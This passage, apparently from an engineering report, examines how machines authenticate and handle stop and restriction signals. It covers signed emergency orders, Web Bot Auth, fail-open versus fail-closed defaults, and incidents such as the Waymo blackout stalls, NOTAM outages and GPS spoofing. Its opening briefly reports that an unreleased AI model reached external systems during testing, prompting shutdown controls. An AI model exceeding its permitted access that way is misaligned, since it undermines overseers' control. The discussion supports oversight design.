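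A month earlier, OpenAI had said it was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems because an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Such limits can fail, so a company also needs to test its shutdown mechanism regularly and have somebody check that a stopped job has actually ended.

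If a 35-second stop had worked on September 20, and the person had ordered it when they acknowledged the alert, the job would have ended less than 19 minutes after the escape. Nearly all of that time would have been spent detecting the problem and getting a person to respond. Faster detection would therefore help more than an instant stop, which would save at most 35 seconds. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

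Cutting off a model's output does not necessarily stop everything the model has started. If an agent has launched a script that copies files to another machine, the script may keep running. Staff would also have to end the script, cancel its access to the files or disconnect the machine.

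## Proving who issued a signal and who received it

Before a robotaxi company redirects its cars in response to an emergency order, it needs to know who sent the order, whether the sender was entitled to send it, whether the text has been altered, and whether the order is still current. A valid signature identifies the sender and rules out alterations, but the company has to check entitlement and timing separately, which people often overlook.

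### Checking the gas-leak order

Suppose the fire department in the gas-leak example sends the robotaxi company this order, in an invented format:

```
number:    412
order:     leave-or-avoid
area:      300 m around 38.580, -121.500
issued:    2026-12-08T14:00:00-08:00
expires:   2026-12-08T16:00:00-08:00
issuer:    City Fire Department (certificate attached)
signature: 9f2c...
```

The company's software makes the first seven checks below and rejects the order if any of them fails. The department makes the last one.

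| Check | What has to be true | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | It matches the text and the department's public key | Someone changes 300 metres to 3,000 on the way |
| Certificate chain | Each certificate leads to one the company already trusts, and none has expired or been withdrawn | A prankster makes a key and labels it "City Fire Department" |
| Area | The circle lies inside the city | A department closes streets in another city |
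| Kind of order | The department may order fleets to leave | The parks department uses its own valid key to clear a street |
| Issue time | It is within five minutes of the company's clock | Someone re-sends last month's order |
| Expiry | It is in the future, and no later than the rules allow | An order closes the street indefinitely |
| Sequence number | It is higher than the last one from this department | Someone re-sends an order from two minutes ago |
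| Acknowledgement | The company returns a signed reply naming order 412 | Someone blocks the order without the department noticing |

US public alerting already runs most of these checks. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, operates IPAWS, which passes alerts from public agencies to broadcasters and mobile networks. The alerts use the OASIS format. FEMA's *Web-Service Interface Design Guidance (IDG)* (2024), a draft manual for programmers, requires a signature on every alert meant for the public. If the signature is invalid, the system returns error 208 and checks nothing further, since an attacker could have written all the other fields. Error 214 means the area extends beyond the agency's territory, 215 means the agency may not send that type of alert, and 303 means the sending time is more than five minutes off. An alert without an expiry time also fails, although OASIS makes that field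 optional. Alerts to mobile phones can last at most 24 hours.

These checks can also reject genuine alerts. Changing even the spacing between fields invalidates the signature, so an alert will fail the check if a program reformats it before forwarding it.

The sequence number lets a receiver reject an outdated order that the five-minute rule would accept. Suppose the leak gets worse, and at 14:02 the department sends order 413 for a radius of 500 metres. At 14:03 an attacker re-sends order 412, which is genuine and only three minutes old. The receiver rejects it because its number is lower than 413. The OASIS format has no sequence number. FEMA requires each agency to give every alert a unique identifier, which helps a receiver recognise a copy but doesn't show when a message is missing. With sequence numbers, a company that receives order 414 straight after 412 knows that it has missed one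 and can ask for it. The department would have to number each company's orders separately, because otherwise an order meant only for the drone operator would look like a missing order to the robotaxi company.

The acknowledgement needs a signature as well. Without one, an attacker who blocked the order could send a fake "received", and the department would not resend it. OASIS defines an "Ack" message type, which means that the recipient has received and accepted the alert. An acknowledgement from the robotaxi company would still not show that any car had left the area.

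An order signed with a stolen key would pass every check if it covered only places within the city and was of a permitted type. These two limits reduce the damage a thief can do.

### Alerts, vehicles, websites and telephones

| Channel | Sender | Entitlement | Alteration | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public alerts | Certificate | FEMA's server looks up the agency's permissions | Signature | Sending time and expiry |
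| Messages between vehicles and roadside equipment | Certificate, without a name for private cars | Permissions inside the certificate | Signature | Time in the message |
| Robots.txt over an encrypted connection | Domain name only | Not covered | Protected during download | Time of download only |
| Telephone order | Call back on a known number | The company's own list | Read the order back | Live conversation |

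According to FEMA, before an agency can send alerts through IPAWS, the federal public alerting system, its staff must take a two-hour online course, sign an agreement and apply for permission to send particular types of alert in a particular area. A designated state official must also sign the application, although tribal governments do not need state approval. IPAWS stores the permissions on its own server, so FEMA can change them without issuing a new certificate.

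Broadcasters check the signature again, and a federal regulation published on eCFR requires them to reject any alert whose signature is invalid. The OASIS standard forbids receivers to reject an alert merely because they cannot check its signature. A receiver can follow both rules, because a signature it cannot check has not been found invalid. But a receiver that does not check signatures would accept a forged alert.

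Cars and roadside equipment exchange radio messages under a standard called IEEE 1609.2. A car can't ask a central server about every message, because each car nearby may broadcast its position ten times a second. Each sender's certificate therefore lists the kinds of message its holder may send, and can also limit where and when the holder may send them. In the European version, for example, a certificate can state whether a roadworks vehicle may announce closed lanes. A transmitter beside the gas leak could broadcast the closure, and a passing car could check the transmitter's permissions even if the mobile network had failed. However, these permissions are harder to withdraw than FEMA's, since every car has to receive a list of cancelled certificates or wait for the old ones to expire. Cars also don't acknowledge the broadcasts, so the fire department would not know which cars had received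 the closure.

If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with enough roadside receivers could track it around the city. To prevent this, the American design gives each car about 20 certificates for each week, and the car switches between them every few minutes. None of them names the car or its owner. The design also divides the records among several organisations so that no single one can link the certificates to a car. A fire department does not need these pseudonyms, and its orders should include its name.

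An encrypted web connection shows a crawler only that example.com served the robots.txt file and that nobody changed it on the way. The newspaper's editor, a contractor or an intruder could have written the file, and the newspaper may not own the photographs the file covers. The protection also ends with the download, so if the crawler's operator passes a copy to another company, that company can't check where it came from. A 2009 message on an OASIS mailing list gives this as a reason to sign alerts at their source. Any recipient can then verify an alert, whether or not the networks that carried it are secure.

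An order by telephone has no cryptographic protection. Callers can fake their caller ID, and software can imitate a voice. The company can call the department back on a number it already has, but if that takes 30 seconds, it uses a quarter of the two minutes that California allows. However, the employee can ask which end of Mill Street the caller means, which may catch an honest mistake that a valid signature would not.

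### Signed requests from agents

Website owners also need to identify the machines that read their signals. A line such as "User-agent: ExampleBot" works only if ExampleBot gives its real name, and the sender can put any name in a request header. With one line of code, a scraper can identify itself as Google's crawler to get favourable treatment, or as Chrome to pass for a human reader.

Some companies publish the network addresses that their agents use. But Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that many agents run on rented cloud machines, where it can be unclear which company is behind an address. They propose that agents sign their requests instead, a method known as Web Bot Auth. An assistant that wants the newspaper's article on the 1998 flood might send this, with line breaks added:

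```
GET /archive/1998/flood.html HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796767200; expires=1796767260;
                 keyid="ba3e64=="; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:abc==:
```

"Signature-Agent" gives the web address where the assistant's operator publishes its public keys. The newspaper's server fetches the keys, picks the one that matches "keyid" and checks the signature. The two long numbers are the start and end times in seconds since 1970, a minute apart in this example. The words in brackets list what the signature covers, which here is the newspaper's domain ("@authority") and the address of the keys.

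A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at assistant.example signed the request. It does not prove who runs assistant.example, whether they are honest, or whether they may read the article. It also does not identify the person using the assistant or show what that person asked for. Developers of payment systems are working on separate signed records of what a customer has authorised, but De Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that even these do not show that the signed shopping cart matched the customer's request.

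The signature in the example does not cover the page address. Anyone who obtained a copy could use it to request any other page on the newspaper's site until it expired, and the draft recommends only that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Agents can include the page address in the signature, but they don't have to. If an owner wants evidence that a crawler fetched robots.txt, the signature must cover that file's address. Otherwise, it shows only that the crawler contacted the site.

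Web Bot Auth only helps a site recognise agents whose operators choose to identify them. As with the agents.txt headers, a crawler can leave the signature out and pass for an ordinary browser. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence of anything about the sender.

The general method for signing web requests, RFC 9421, has been a finished standard since 2024, but Web Bot Auth is still a draft. An IETF working group published its version in September 2026, replacing Meunier and Major's individual draft, last updated in August. The group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*.

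OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025, and Cloudflare checks signatures for the websites on its network. According to the same blog post, Cloudflare recommends that signatures expire after about a minute. Support from a few large companies is weak evidence of wider use, and a site that relied on signatures alone today would fail to recognise many legitimate agents.

### What identity systems cost

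The United States has nearly 30,000 fire departments, most of them staffed mostly or entirely by volunteers. Each department that wanted to sign its own orders would have to keep a private key safe, renew its certificate and replace both when the person in charge left. Public alerting involves similar work. Agencies must obtain compatible software, complete initial training and take part in monthly tests. An agency that misses three tests in a row loses access to the live system until it passes one, according to FEMA's *Alerting Authorities*. That rule keeps untrained people from sending alerts, but it could also shut out a small department that was too busy to take part in the tests.

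Keys must also be delivered carefully. FEMA's *IPAWS Adoption Checklist* (2015) describes emailing the certificate and giving the password by telephone, so that someone who broke into the email account would not get both.

Expired certificates can disable an entire network. In 2019 a certificate installed in every broadcaster's alerting device was due to expire on November 8, but its replacement came out only on October 28. FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Supplies Guidance Regarding the Emergency Alert* (2019) warned that devices without the new certificate would reject genuine alerts from IPAWS. The FCC, which regulates broadcasting, gave stations up to 60 days after the expiry date to install the replacement. Alerts to mobile phones and those that stations relay over the air did not depend on the certificate. A fire department needs a similar backup, most obviously the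 telephone.

A county dispatch centre could reduce the work by holding one key for all the small departments it serves. FEMA's alerts already have a field for naming an agency when another agency sends the alert on its behalf. But anyone who stole the county's key could close streets in every town it covered.

The cryptography adds almost no delay. In a sample log in FEMA's manual, a mobile carrier's test system accepted an alert 0.9 seconds after FEMA received it. A dispatcher who spends a minute looking for a password delays the fire department more than all the computers involved, so the key should be ready to use at the dispatcher's desk before an emergency.

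If every user of an assistant signed requests with a separate key, websites could also track each person from site to site. Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company or a role instead. A website then can't tell the assistant's users apart, so if one user floods the site with requests, the site may have to slow the assistant down for everyone.

The power to decide which agents to accept is harder to manage. Anyone can publish a key for Web Bot Auth without permission, but a shop that receives a signed request from an unfamiliar address still has to decide whether to let the agent in. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an early draft, proposes that agents publish a card with their identity, keys, purpose and expected number of requests. The agent's operator writes the card, so the shop can't rely on the stated purpose. Few shops will investigate thousands of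 agents themselves, so most will probably use a list somebody else maintains.

Whoever maintains a popular list could shut a new agent out of much of the web by leaving it off. Cloudflare is well placed to run such a list because so many websites use its network. A company with its own shopping agent, such as Amazon, would have a reason to exclude rivals. The operator of a list should publish its criteria, give reasons for refusals and let agents appeal, and site owners should be able to switch to another list. FEMA has comparable power over who may send public alerts, but as a government agency it answers to courts and elected officials.

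### Why reopening needs stronger proof than closing

The company should accept weaker evidence for a message closing Mill Street than for one reopening it, because a forged closure would send robotaxis on a detour, while a forged reopening would send them into the gas.

Let p be the probability that a message is genuine, C the cost of keeping cars out of a safe street, and H the harm of sending them into a dangerous one. Assume that the street is safe if the closure is forged, and still dangerous if the reopening is forged. Obeying the closure is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, and obeying the reopening is better when p × C is greater than (1 − p) × H. This gives two thresholds:

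- obey a closure if p > C / (C + H)
- obey a reopening if p > H / (C + H)

If a wrong entry is 20 times as bad as a needless detour, the company should obey a closure that is about 5% likely to be genuine, but obey a reopening only if it is more than 95% likely to be genuine. An unverified telephone call could be enough for the closure but far from enough for the reopening.

Such a low threshold invites hoaxes, and C grows with the size and length of the closure. A hoax call that closed the whole city to robotaxis for a day would do serious damage. A company could act on an unverified call to close a small area for ten minutes, and require a signed order for anything larger or longer. An order also needs strong proof when the exclusion itself is dangerous. For example, closing the only road out of a town during a wildfire could kill people.

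The same distinction applies to changes to an existing order. An update that shrinks the circle from 300 metres to 100, or moves the end time from 16:00 to 15:00, reopens part of the closure and should meet the higher standard. An extension to 17:00 adds to the closure and can meet the lower one.

FEMA requires a cancellation to name the sender, identifier and sending time of the alert it cancels. The system rejects the cancellation if that alert has expired or already been cancelled. These rules prevent a vague "all clear" from ending the wrong alert. But alerts and cancellations have the same signature requirement, so a thief with an agency's key could probably end an alert as easily as start one. For the gas leak, a second officer could sign the reopening with a separate key, or the company could call the department back, since a minute's delay in reopening a street puts nobody in danger.

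The street also reopens at 16:00 if nobody sends anything. An attacker can't forge that time, because the department signed it as part of the original order. But an attacker who set the company's clock forward could end the closure early.

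## Missing, late and out-of-date signals

A robotaxi company that has received no message about Mill Street can't tell whether the street is open. There may be no closure, firefighters may have closed the street but not yet told the dispatcher, or the network may have lost the dispatcher's order.

### A regular "no restrictions" message

The issuer can remove part of this ambiguity by sending a message at regular intervals even when there is nothing to report. In the gas-leak example, the fire department might send a signed message like this every minute:

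```
number:       411
restrictions: none
issued:       2026-12-08T13:59:00-08:00
expires:      2026-12-08T14:02:30-08:00
```

Suppose the network fails at 13:59:30. The closure order sent at 14:00 never arrives, and neither do the regular messages due at 14:01 and 14:02. Message 411 expires at 14:02:30, and the company's software can then tell staff to phone the department. If the department didn't send regular messages, the company would have no reason to suspect a problem.

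Once the closure starts, the regular message should list order 412 instead of "none", so that a company that missed the order learns about it within a minute. "None" means only that the department has published no restrictions, so there may still be a closure that nobody has reported to the dispatcher.

A shorter expiry time reveals a failure sooner but causes more false alarms. If the network loses one message in 100 at random, a message that lasts 90 seconds would expire without a replacement about once every 100 minutes. One that lasts three and a half minutes would do so only if the network lost three messages in a row, which would happen about once every two years. Real losses tend to come in clusters, so false alarms would be more common than that.

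### How long an old copy stays useful

When the channel fails, a machine still has the last data it received. If new restrictions appear at random at an average rate r, the chance that a copy of age t is missing at least one is 1 − e^(−rt). The rates below are invented.

| Signal | New restrictions | Age of copy | Chance that it is missing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency closures in a city | 2 a day | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
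| Emergency closures in a city | 2 a day | 1 hour | 8% |
| Emergency closures in a city | 2 a day | 24 hours | 86% |
| One website's robots.txt | 2 a year | 24 hours | 0.5% |

A day-old copy is therefore usually recent enough for a robots.txt file but not for a map of emergency closures. The chance that a missing closure lies on a particular car's route is much lower than the citywide figures. But the formula assumes that closures are independent of network failures, and an earthquake can cause dozens of closures and cut off the network in the same minute.

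An order can also arrive late. If the gas-leak order expires at 16:00 and reaches the company at 15:50, it still applies for ten minutes. The company should obey it and tell the department about the delay, because the fire crew may have assumed since 14:00 that the cars were staying away.

### When robots.txt is missing or unreachable

*RFC 9309* sets different defaults for a robots.txt file that does not exist and one that the server fails to deliver.

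| What happens when the crawler asks for the file | What the crawler does |
|---|---|
| The server sends it | Follows every line it can read |
| The server answers "Not found" or gives another code from 400 to 499 | May fetch anything on the site |
| The server redirects the crawler more than five times in a row | May treat the file as missing |
| The server returns an error from 500 to 599, or the network fails | Must treat the whole site as off limits |
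| The error lasts for a long time, for example 30 days | May treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy |

A "not found" response to a request for robots.txt means that the server is working and the owner has not put a file there. If crawlers treated that response as a refusal, the site of every owner who had never heard of robots.txt would disappear from search engines. After a server error, the crawler can't tell whether the file exists, and there may be one that forbids all crawling.

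The server may also be failing because it is overloaded, the problem that first led Koster to propose robots.txt. A crawler that stays away gives the server a chance to recover, and usually loses little by coming back later. The 30-day provision prevents a permanent fault in one file from keeping a site out of search forever.

The range from 400 to 499 includes code 429, "Too Many Requests", which a server sends when a visitor should slow down. Read literally, the standard therefore lets a crawler that gets this code fetch the whole site. It would be better to treat code 429 like a server error.

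Accidentally deleting robots.txt also removes its restrictions. If the invented newspaper's file is lost during a redesign, crawlers may start fetching /archive/ the next time they check for it. A crawler designed to be cautious could keep following the previous day's copy for a few more days after finding the file missing, though the standard does not require this.

The standard is also unclear about whether crawlers may rely on a stored copy of the file during a server error. It requires them to assume that everything is off limits, but it also lifts the usual 24-hour limit on stored copies while the file is unreachable. During an outage, one crawler might stop crawling the newspaper's site while another continues under last week's rules.

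### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. By default, drivers treat a junction with a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's cars follow the same rule and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

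Sometimes, however, a car asked a remote worker to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. According to Waymo's filing to California's Public Utilities Commission (2026), lights began to fail around noon without causing its cars notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

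A queue can behave this way even if conditions worsen only gradually, so a fleet can cope for hours and then get stuck. In a hypothetical example, ten remote workers each need 20 seconds per request, so together they can answer 30 a minute. At 25 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 35, the queue grows by five cars every minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach a worker.

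The California State Assembly records 1,593 stops of two minutes or more and 31 calls from dispatchers trying to get cars moved, including one that Waymo left on hold for 53 minutes. San Francisco's mayor eventually demanded that Waymo's chief executive take the company's cars off the streets.

Some accounts have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but according to Waymo's filing only 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so many must have stopped more than once. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that in more than 96% of cases the car later drove on by itself.

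That percentage is a poor measure of how much the cars got in the way, because a car that drives off after ten minutes has still blocked the road for ten minutes. Even if every stop had lasted only the two-minute minimum, the stops would add up to 53 hours. According to SFCTA, at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

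At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests had slowed responses both to its cars and on its emergency hotline, which was supposed to be the backup when a car got stuck. California's requirement to answer such calls within 30 seconds did not take effect until July.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more information and reduces requests, because one message to the fleet can replace hundreds of them. Staff will have to keep the marked region up to date, since power often returns to some neighbourhoods before others.

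KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that city supervisors doubted Waymo's promises were enough. The company declined to tell them how many cars it has per remote worker. Without that ratio, outsiders can't estimate how large a surge would overwhelm the workers again.

### Failures of the NOTAM system

The FAA's system for distributing NOTAMs, its notices to pilots, failed late on January 10, 2023. The next morning the FAA ordered airlines to pause all domestic departures until 9 a.m. Eastern time so it could check the flight and safety information. It lifted the order at about 8:50. The failure disrupted more than 11,000 flights and led to the first nationwide ground stop since 2001, according to The Star's *US FAA pilot safety messaging system resumes operations after outage* (2025).

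FAA (2023) reported that a preliminary review found contractors had mistakenly deleted files while repairing the synchronisation between the main database and a backup. The backup did not prevent the outage. A backup that constantly copies the main database can copy its errors too, so an operator also needs an older copy that routine maintenance can't alter.

The FAA had good reason to stop departures. Most notices concern minor matters such as a broken taxiway light, but nobody could be sure the data was complete, and a missing notice might have been about a closed runway. The order did not apply to aircraft already in the air, which could not simply stop. The FAA let Newark and Atlanta resume departures early because of air traffic congestion there.

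Later outages did less damage. When the system failed on a Saturday night in February 2025, a backup was in place and the failure did not affect air traffic, according to Shepardson. The FAA set up a hotline and promised updates on the system's status every 30 minutes. Another outage followed in March.

The FAA has also developed a way to issue new notices during an outage. Its *Candidate NOTAM Contingency System* describes a separate website for "candidate" notices, which authorised staff can publish before the main system has recorded them. Its outage message *NOTAM System Outage* directs pilots to one website for notices from before the outage and another for candidate notices. Airports have to telephone to issue a candidate notice or cancel an existing one.

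This is much better than silence, but a pilot who checks only the first website will see a normal-looking list that lacks the newest restrictions. Candidate notices also have no NOTAM numbers, so a pilot can't spot a missing one by a gap in the numbering.

A replacement, the NOTAM Management Service, is partly in place. The U.S. Department of Transportation had planned to retire one of the two old systems in February 2026 and the other in late spring. The FAA shut down the first in April, and in May General Aviation News' *First Phase of NOTAM Overhaul Completed* (2026) reported that the second would follow later in the year.

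The new service did not prevent another nationwide ground stop on November 13, 2026, because the fault was elsewhere. Radar and communications data became unstable at air traffic control centres, and the stop lasted about five hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy attributed the instability to overloaded older network equipment, and CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites sources who blamed a network update.

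By late that evening, airlines had cancelled or failed to operate 8,267 of the day's 26,284 scheduled US departures, according to Airways' *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop; Duffy Cites Legacy Network Problems*. Some of those flights may have had unrelated problems such as bad weather. If the sources are right about the update, maintenance work set off both this failure and the one in 2023. Operators should therefore test their fallback before changing a shared system, and change it when few machines depend on it.

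### A rule for choosing the default

The choice between failing open and failing closed depends on four quantities:

- q, the chance that a restriction applies although the machine has received no signal
- H, the harm of carrying on if it does
- S, the harm done when one machine stops
- k, the factor by which each stop becomes more harmful when many machines stop together (1 for a machine that stops alone)

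Carrying on has an expected harm of q × H for each machine, and stopping has a harm of k × S. Stopping is the better default when:

q × H > k × S

Suppose driving into a dangerous closed street is 200 times as bad as leaving one robotaxi stopped in the road. On an ordinary day, the chance of an unreported closure ahead might be one in 1,000. The expected harm of driving on is then a fifth of the harm of stopping, so a car that loses its connection should keep driving.

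After an earthquake, the chance might be one in 50. Carrying on is then four times as harmful as a single stop, so a car on its own should stop. But if the whole fleet has lost its connection, the stopped cars may block fire engines and each other. If that makes each stop ten times as harmful, stopping is again worse than carrying on, and the cars should keep moving until they can get off the road.

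So the same disaster can raise both q and k. A designer who estimates them from ordinary days will underestimate both the danger of carrying on and the danger of stopping. A car that loses its connection also can't detect whether 800 others have lost theirs, so the company has to choose a default that works in both cases.

The rule compares only two actions, but a third is often better than either. A robotaxi can drive slowly to a parking space, and a crawler can try again in an hour. Designers should look for such an action first and use the inequality only if they can't find one.

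### Four machines without a signal

| Machine | Harm of wrongly carrying on | Harm of stopping | If many stop together | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler facing a server error | Copies pages the owner has closed, adds to the load | Its copy of the site gets older | The server can recover | Stop and try again later |
| Robotaxi without a connection | Drives into a hidden hazard | Blocks a lane | The city may come to a standstill | Leave the road and park |
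| Drone low on battery | Enters a closed zone | Falls, or lands somewhere dangerous | Several may need the same landing site | Fly to a safe landing site |
| Agent midway through a payment | Pays although someone has halted it | Leaves the payment unresolved | Many unresolved payments for staff to sort out | Settle this payment, start no others |

Failing closed suits crawlers because a thousand of them stopping together do less harm than the same number stopping separately (k is less than 1). Each crawler that stays away reduces the load on the server. For robotaxis, k is well above 1, because stopped vehicles can block each other and ambulances.

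A robotaxi that loses its connection should finish crossing any junction it is in, stay out of every closure on the last map it received and park in the nearest legal space. It should stop in a traffic lane only if it can't drive safely. Parking in the nearest space also spreads the cars out. If they all headed for the same depot, they would queue outside it, and the depot might have no power either. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's facilities lost power, and the company brought its cars back in waves.

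Suppose a delivery drone loses its connection with ten minutes of battery left, six minutes from its base and two minutes from a prepared emergency landing site. If its default is to hold position until the signal returns, after four minutes it can no longer reach the base, and after eight it can't reach the emergency site either. Unless the connection returns in time, the drone will crash when its battery runs out.

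The drone should instead leave early, while it can still reach either home or the emergency site. If its map is only a few minutes old, a new zone on the way home is unlikely, and the drone can fly back around the zones on the map. If the map is hours old, the emergency site is the better choice because the flight there is shorter. The operator has to choose that site before take-off, since a drone short of power has little time to look for one.

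A software agent can also be halfway through an action when a stop signal becomes unreadable. Suppose a travel agent's software is paying $400 for a hotel room, and its harness checks a halt flag before each step. If the harness can't read the flag before the payment goes out, it should fail closed and hold the payment, because a delay would do little harm and a wrong payment may be hard to recover.

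If the flag becomes unreadable after the agent has sent the payment but before the bank replies, stopping does not reverse the payment, and the customer may have paid without getting a room. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice.

The usual solution is to give each payment a unique number, called an idempotency key. If the bank receives the same number again, it returns the result of the first attempt instead of taking another $400. The harness can then let the agent check the payment's result, record it, and confirm or cancel the room, while blocking any new payment. If the bank doesn't respond to that check either, the harness should save the number and hand the case to a person.

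## False and forged signals

A robotaxi company may receive an order closing Mill Street when the street is safe. Somebody may have forged the order or re-sent a genuine one from last month. The fire department may have sent it by mistake, or an official may have sent it knowing the street was safe. Signature and time checks can stop forgeries and old copies but not mistakes or abuse, because in those cases the genuine issuer sent the order through the proper system.

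| Case | Example | Does a signature check catch it? | Do time and sequence checks catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged message | Hijacked US broadcast equipment, 2013 | Yes, if every device that accepts messages makes the check | Not reliably, since a forger can write today's date |
| Genuine old message replayed | Recorded US test alert, 2014 | No, the signature would still be valid | Yes |
| Genuine issuer's mistake | Hawaii missile alert, 2018 | No | No |
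| Genuine issuer's abuse | Ferguson flight restriction, 2014, if the police's real aim was to keep out the press | No | No |

### A forged alert and a replayed one

On February 11, 2013, viewers of KRTV in Great Falls, Montana, heard the usual emergency tones and then a warning that "the bodies of the dead are rising from their graves". TV Technology's *CAP EAS hack attack* describes how a hacker had taken control of the station's alerting equipment. Counts of the affected stations vary, but *FCC Issues EAS Security Warning* (2013) gives ten television stations in five states.

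*Hacked alert systems warn of zombies* (MPR News, 2013) reports that the head of Michigan's broadcasting association linked the breach there to default passwords that stations had never changed. FEMA said its own alerting system had not been breached, according to Next TV's *FCC Urges Stations, Cable Ops to Shore Up Emergency Alert Defenses*. The attackers did not need to break any cryptography, and a signature on FEMA's alerts could not help, because the false message started inside the stations' own equipment, after the point where a signature would normally be checked. A robotaxi company has the same weakness if an intruder can log in to its dispatch software and draw a closure on the map.

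The FCC told stations to change their passwords and check their queues for unauthorised alerts. The queue check is easy to forget, but an intruder who has lost access may have left a message scheduled for the following week.

On October 24, 2014, the radio host Bobby Bones set off false alerts by accident when he played a recording of an earlier nationwide test while complaining about a test that had interrupted a World Series game. More than 70 stations carried his show, and some of them retransmitted the alert, causing what FCC (2015) calls "a multi-state cascade" of false alerts on radio and television. CommLawBlog's *A one-time only broadcast leads to a “multi-state cascade” of false alarms* (2015) explains that the recording dated from November 2011 and that some equipment further down the chain was not set to recognise the old date; comparing it with the current date would have stopped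 the cascade.

### Hawaii's missile alert

Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false alert through the correct system on January 13, 2018. People across the state received phone and broadcast warnings of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL".

The agency was holding a drill. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC, describes a series of small failures. The night supervisor started the drill around the shift change, and the day supervisor did not realise it would involve the day staff. The recording used for the drill contained the word "exercise" three times, but also the text of a live alert. One employee concluded that the threat was real and sent the warning. The agency did not require a second person to approve it.

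The four national mobile carriers and most broadcasters in the alert system passed on the message within seconds. McGinnis notes that the system does not let them question whether an alert is wrong.

After Hawaii's false missile alert, the state's Emergency Management Agency took 13 minutes to make its first announcement on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction over the systems that had carried the alert, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The agency's checklist had no procedure for an "all clear". Meanwhile, many 911 calls did not connect because of congestion, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

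This alert would have passed every technical check. The sender was genuine and had the authority to warn the whole state, and the message's timestamp was accurate. Calling the employee to confirm the alert would not have helped either, because he believed it was true.

### Cones on robotaxis

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars in San Francisco to protest the city's use as a testing ground. The cars turned on their flashing lights and stayed where they were until someone removed the cones. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* counts dozens of these incidents over a few months.

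Anyone can buy a cone, and it carries no message or issuer that a car could authenticate. Cones have authority because road crews normally place them, and the protesters took advantage of this. The cars were too easy to stop with a false signal, and they also sometimes ignored real ones. In the same report, San Francisco's police and fire departments list 55 incidents in six months in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue work, some by driving through emergency tape.

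Stopping was a reasonable default for a car with a cone on its hood, because the cone might slide into traffic or block a sensor, and the car could not remove it. Software could learn to distinguish such a cone from one marking a closed lane. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral researcher who studied open-source driving software, told a reporter that developers make cars as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious, and that this can make a car stop when it is safe to drive.

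The harm to the companies was modest. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little impact on its fleet, though it had an obvious reason to play them down. The protesters told Mission Local that company teams could arrive within ten minutes, which would be a long delay for a fire engine stuck behind the car. The California State Assembly mentions the cones in explaining why companies must now report stuck cars, because the state had previously learned of these stops only from the news and social media.

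### A false position

A geofence works only if the machine calculates its position correctly. Most drones and aircraft do this from satellite signals, which a transmitter on the ground can jam, leaving the receiver without a position. The transmitter can also imitate the signals, which is called spoofing, so that the receiver calculates a false position. A spoofed drone may have a genuine, signed map of restricted zones and still fly into one, or stop for a boundary that is many kilometres away.

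In September 2023, the crew of an Embraer business jet flying over Iraq noticed the autopilot turning left and right for no reason. The aircraft's systems showed it about 80 nautical miles off track. The crew told OPSGROUP, an association of flight operators, that they had nearly entered Iranian airspace without clearance. OPSGROUP's *FAA warning issued, further serious navigation failures reported* (2023) collected 20 similar reports. It points out that Iran had missile bases just across the border and had accidentally shot down a passenger aircraft in 2020.

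Pilots expected a milder failure because aircraft also carry an inertial system, which tracks movement without outside signals. Many modern inertial systems correct their drift using satellite positions, and OPSGROUP suspects that the false positions entered them through these corrections. The Embraer's crew recovered by asking air traffic controllers to guide them by radar.

A month later, as a jet left Tel Aviv, its navigation system showed it above Beirut. The crew told OPSGROUP that a controller had warned them they were heading for a forbidden area.

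Spoofing can also trigger a drone's geofence by giving the drone a false position. C4ADS's *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), a non-profit's investigation, found 9,883 suspected cases of spoofing in Russia, Crimea and Syria, affecting 1,311 ships. The ships' receivers placed them at airports. C4ISRNET's *Did Russia spoof coastal GPS to protect Putin from drones* (2019) says this was likely because manufacturers had programmed most drones to avoid airports. Sending a false airport position may therefore keep drones away from a president.

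This explanation is plausible, and C4ADS found that spoofing closely followed the Russian president's movements. But its data came from ships, not drones. C4ADS also searched specifically for ships that reported positions at airports, which partly explains why all the ships it found did so. Faking an airport position should be less effective against newer DJI drones, which warn the pilot instead of stopping.

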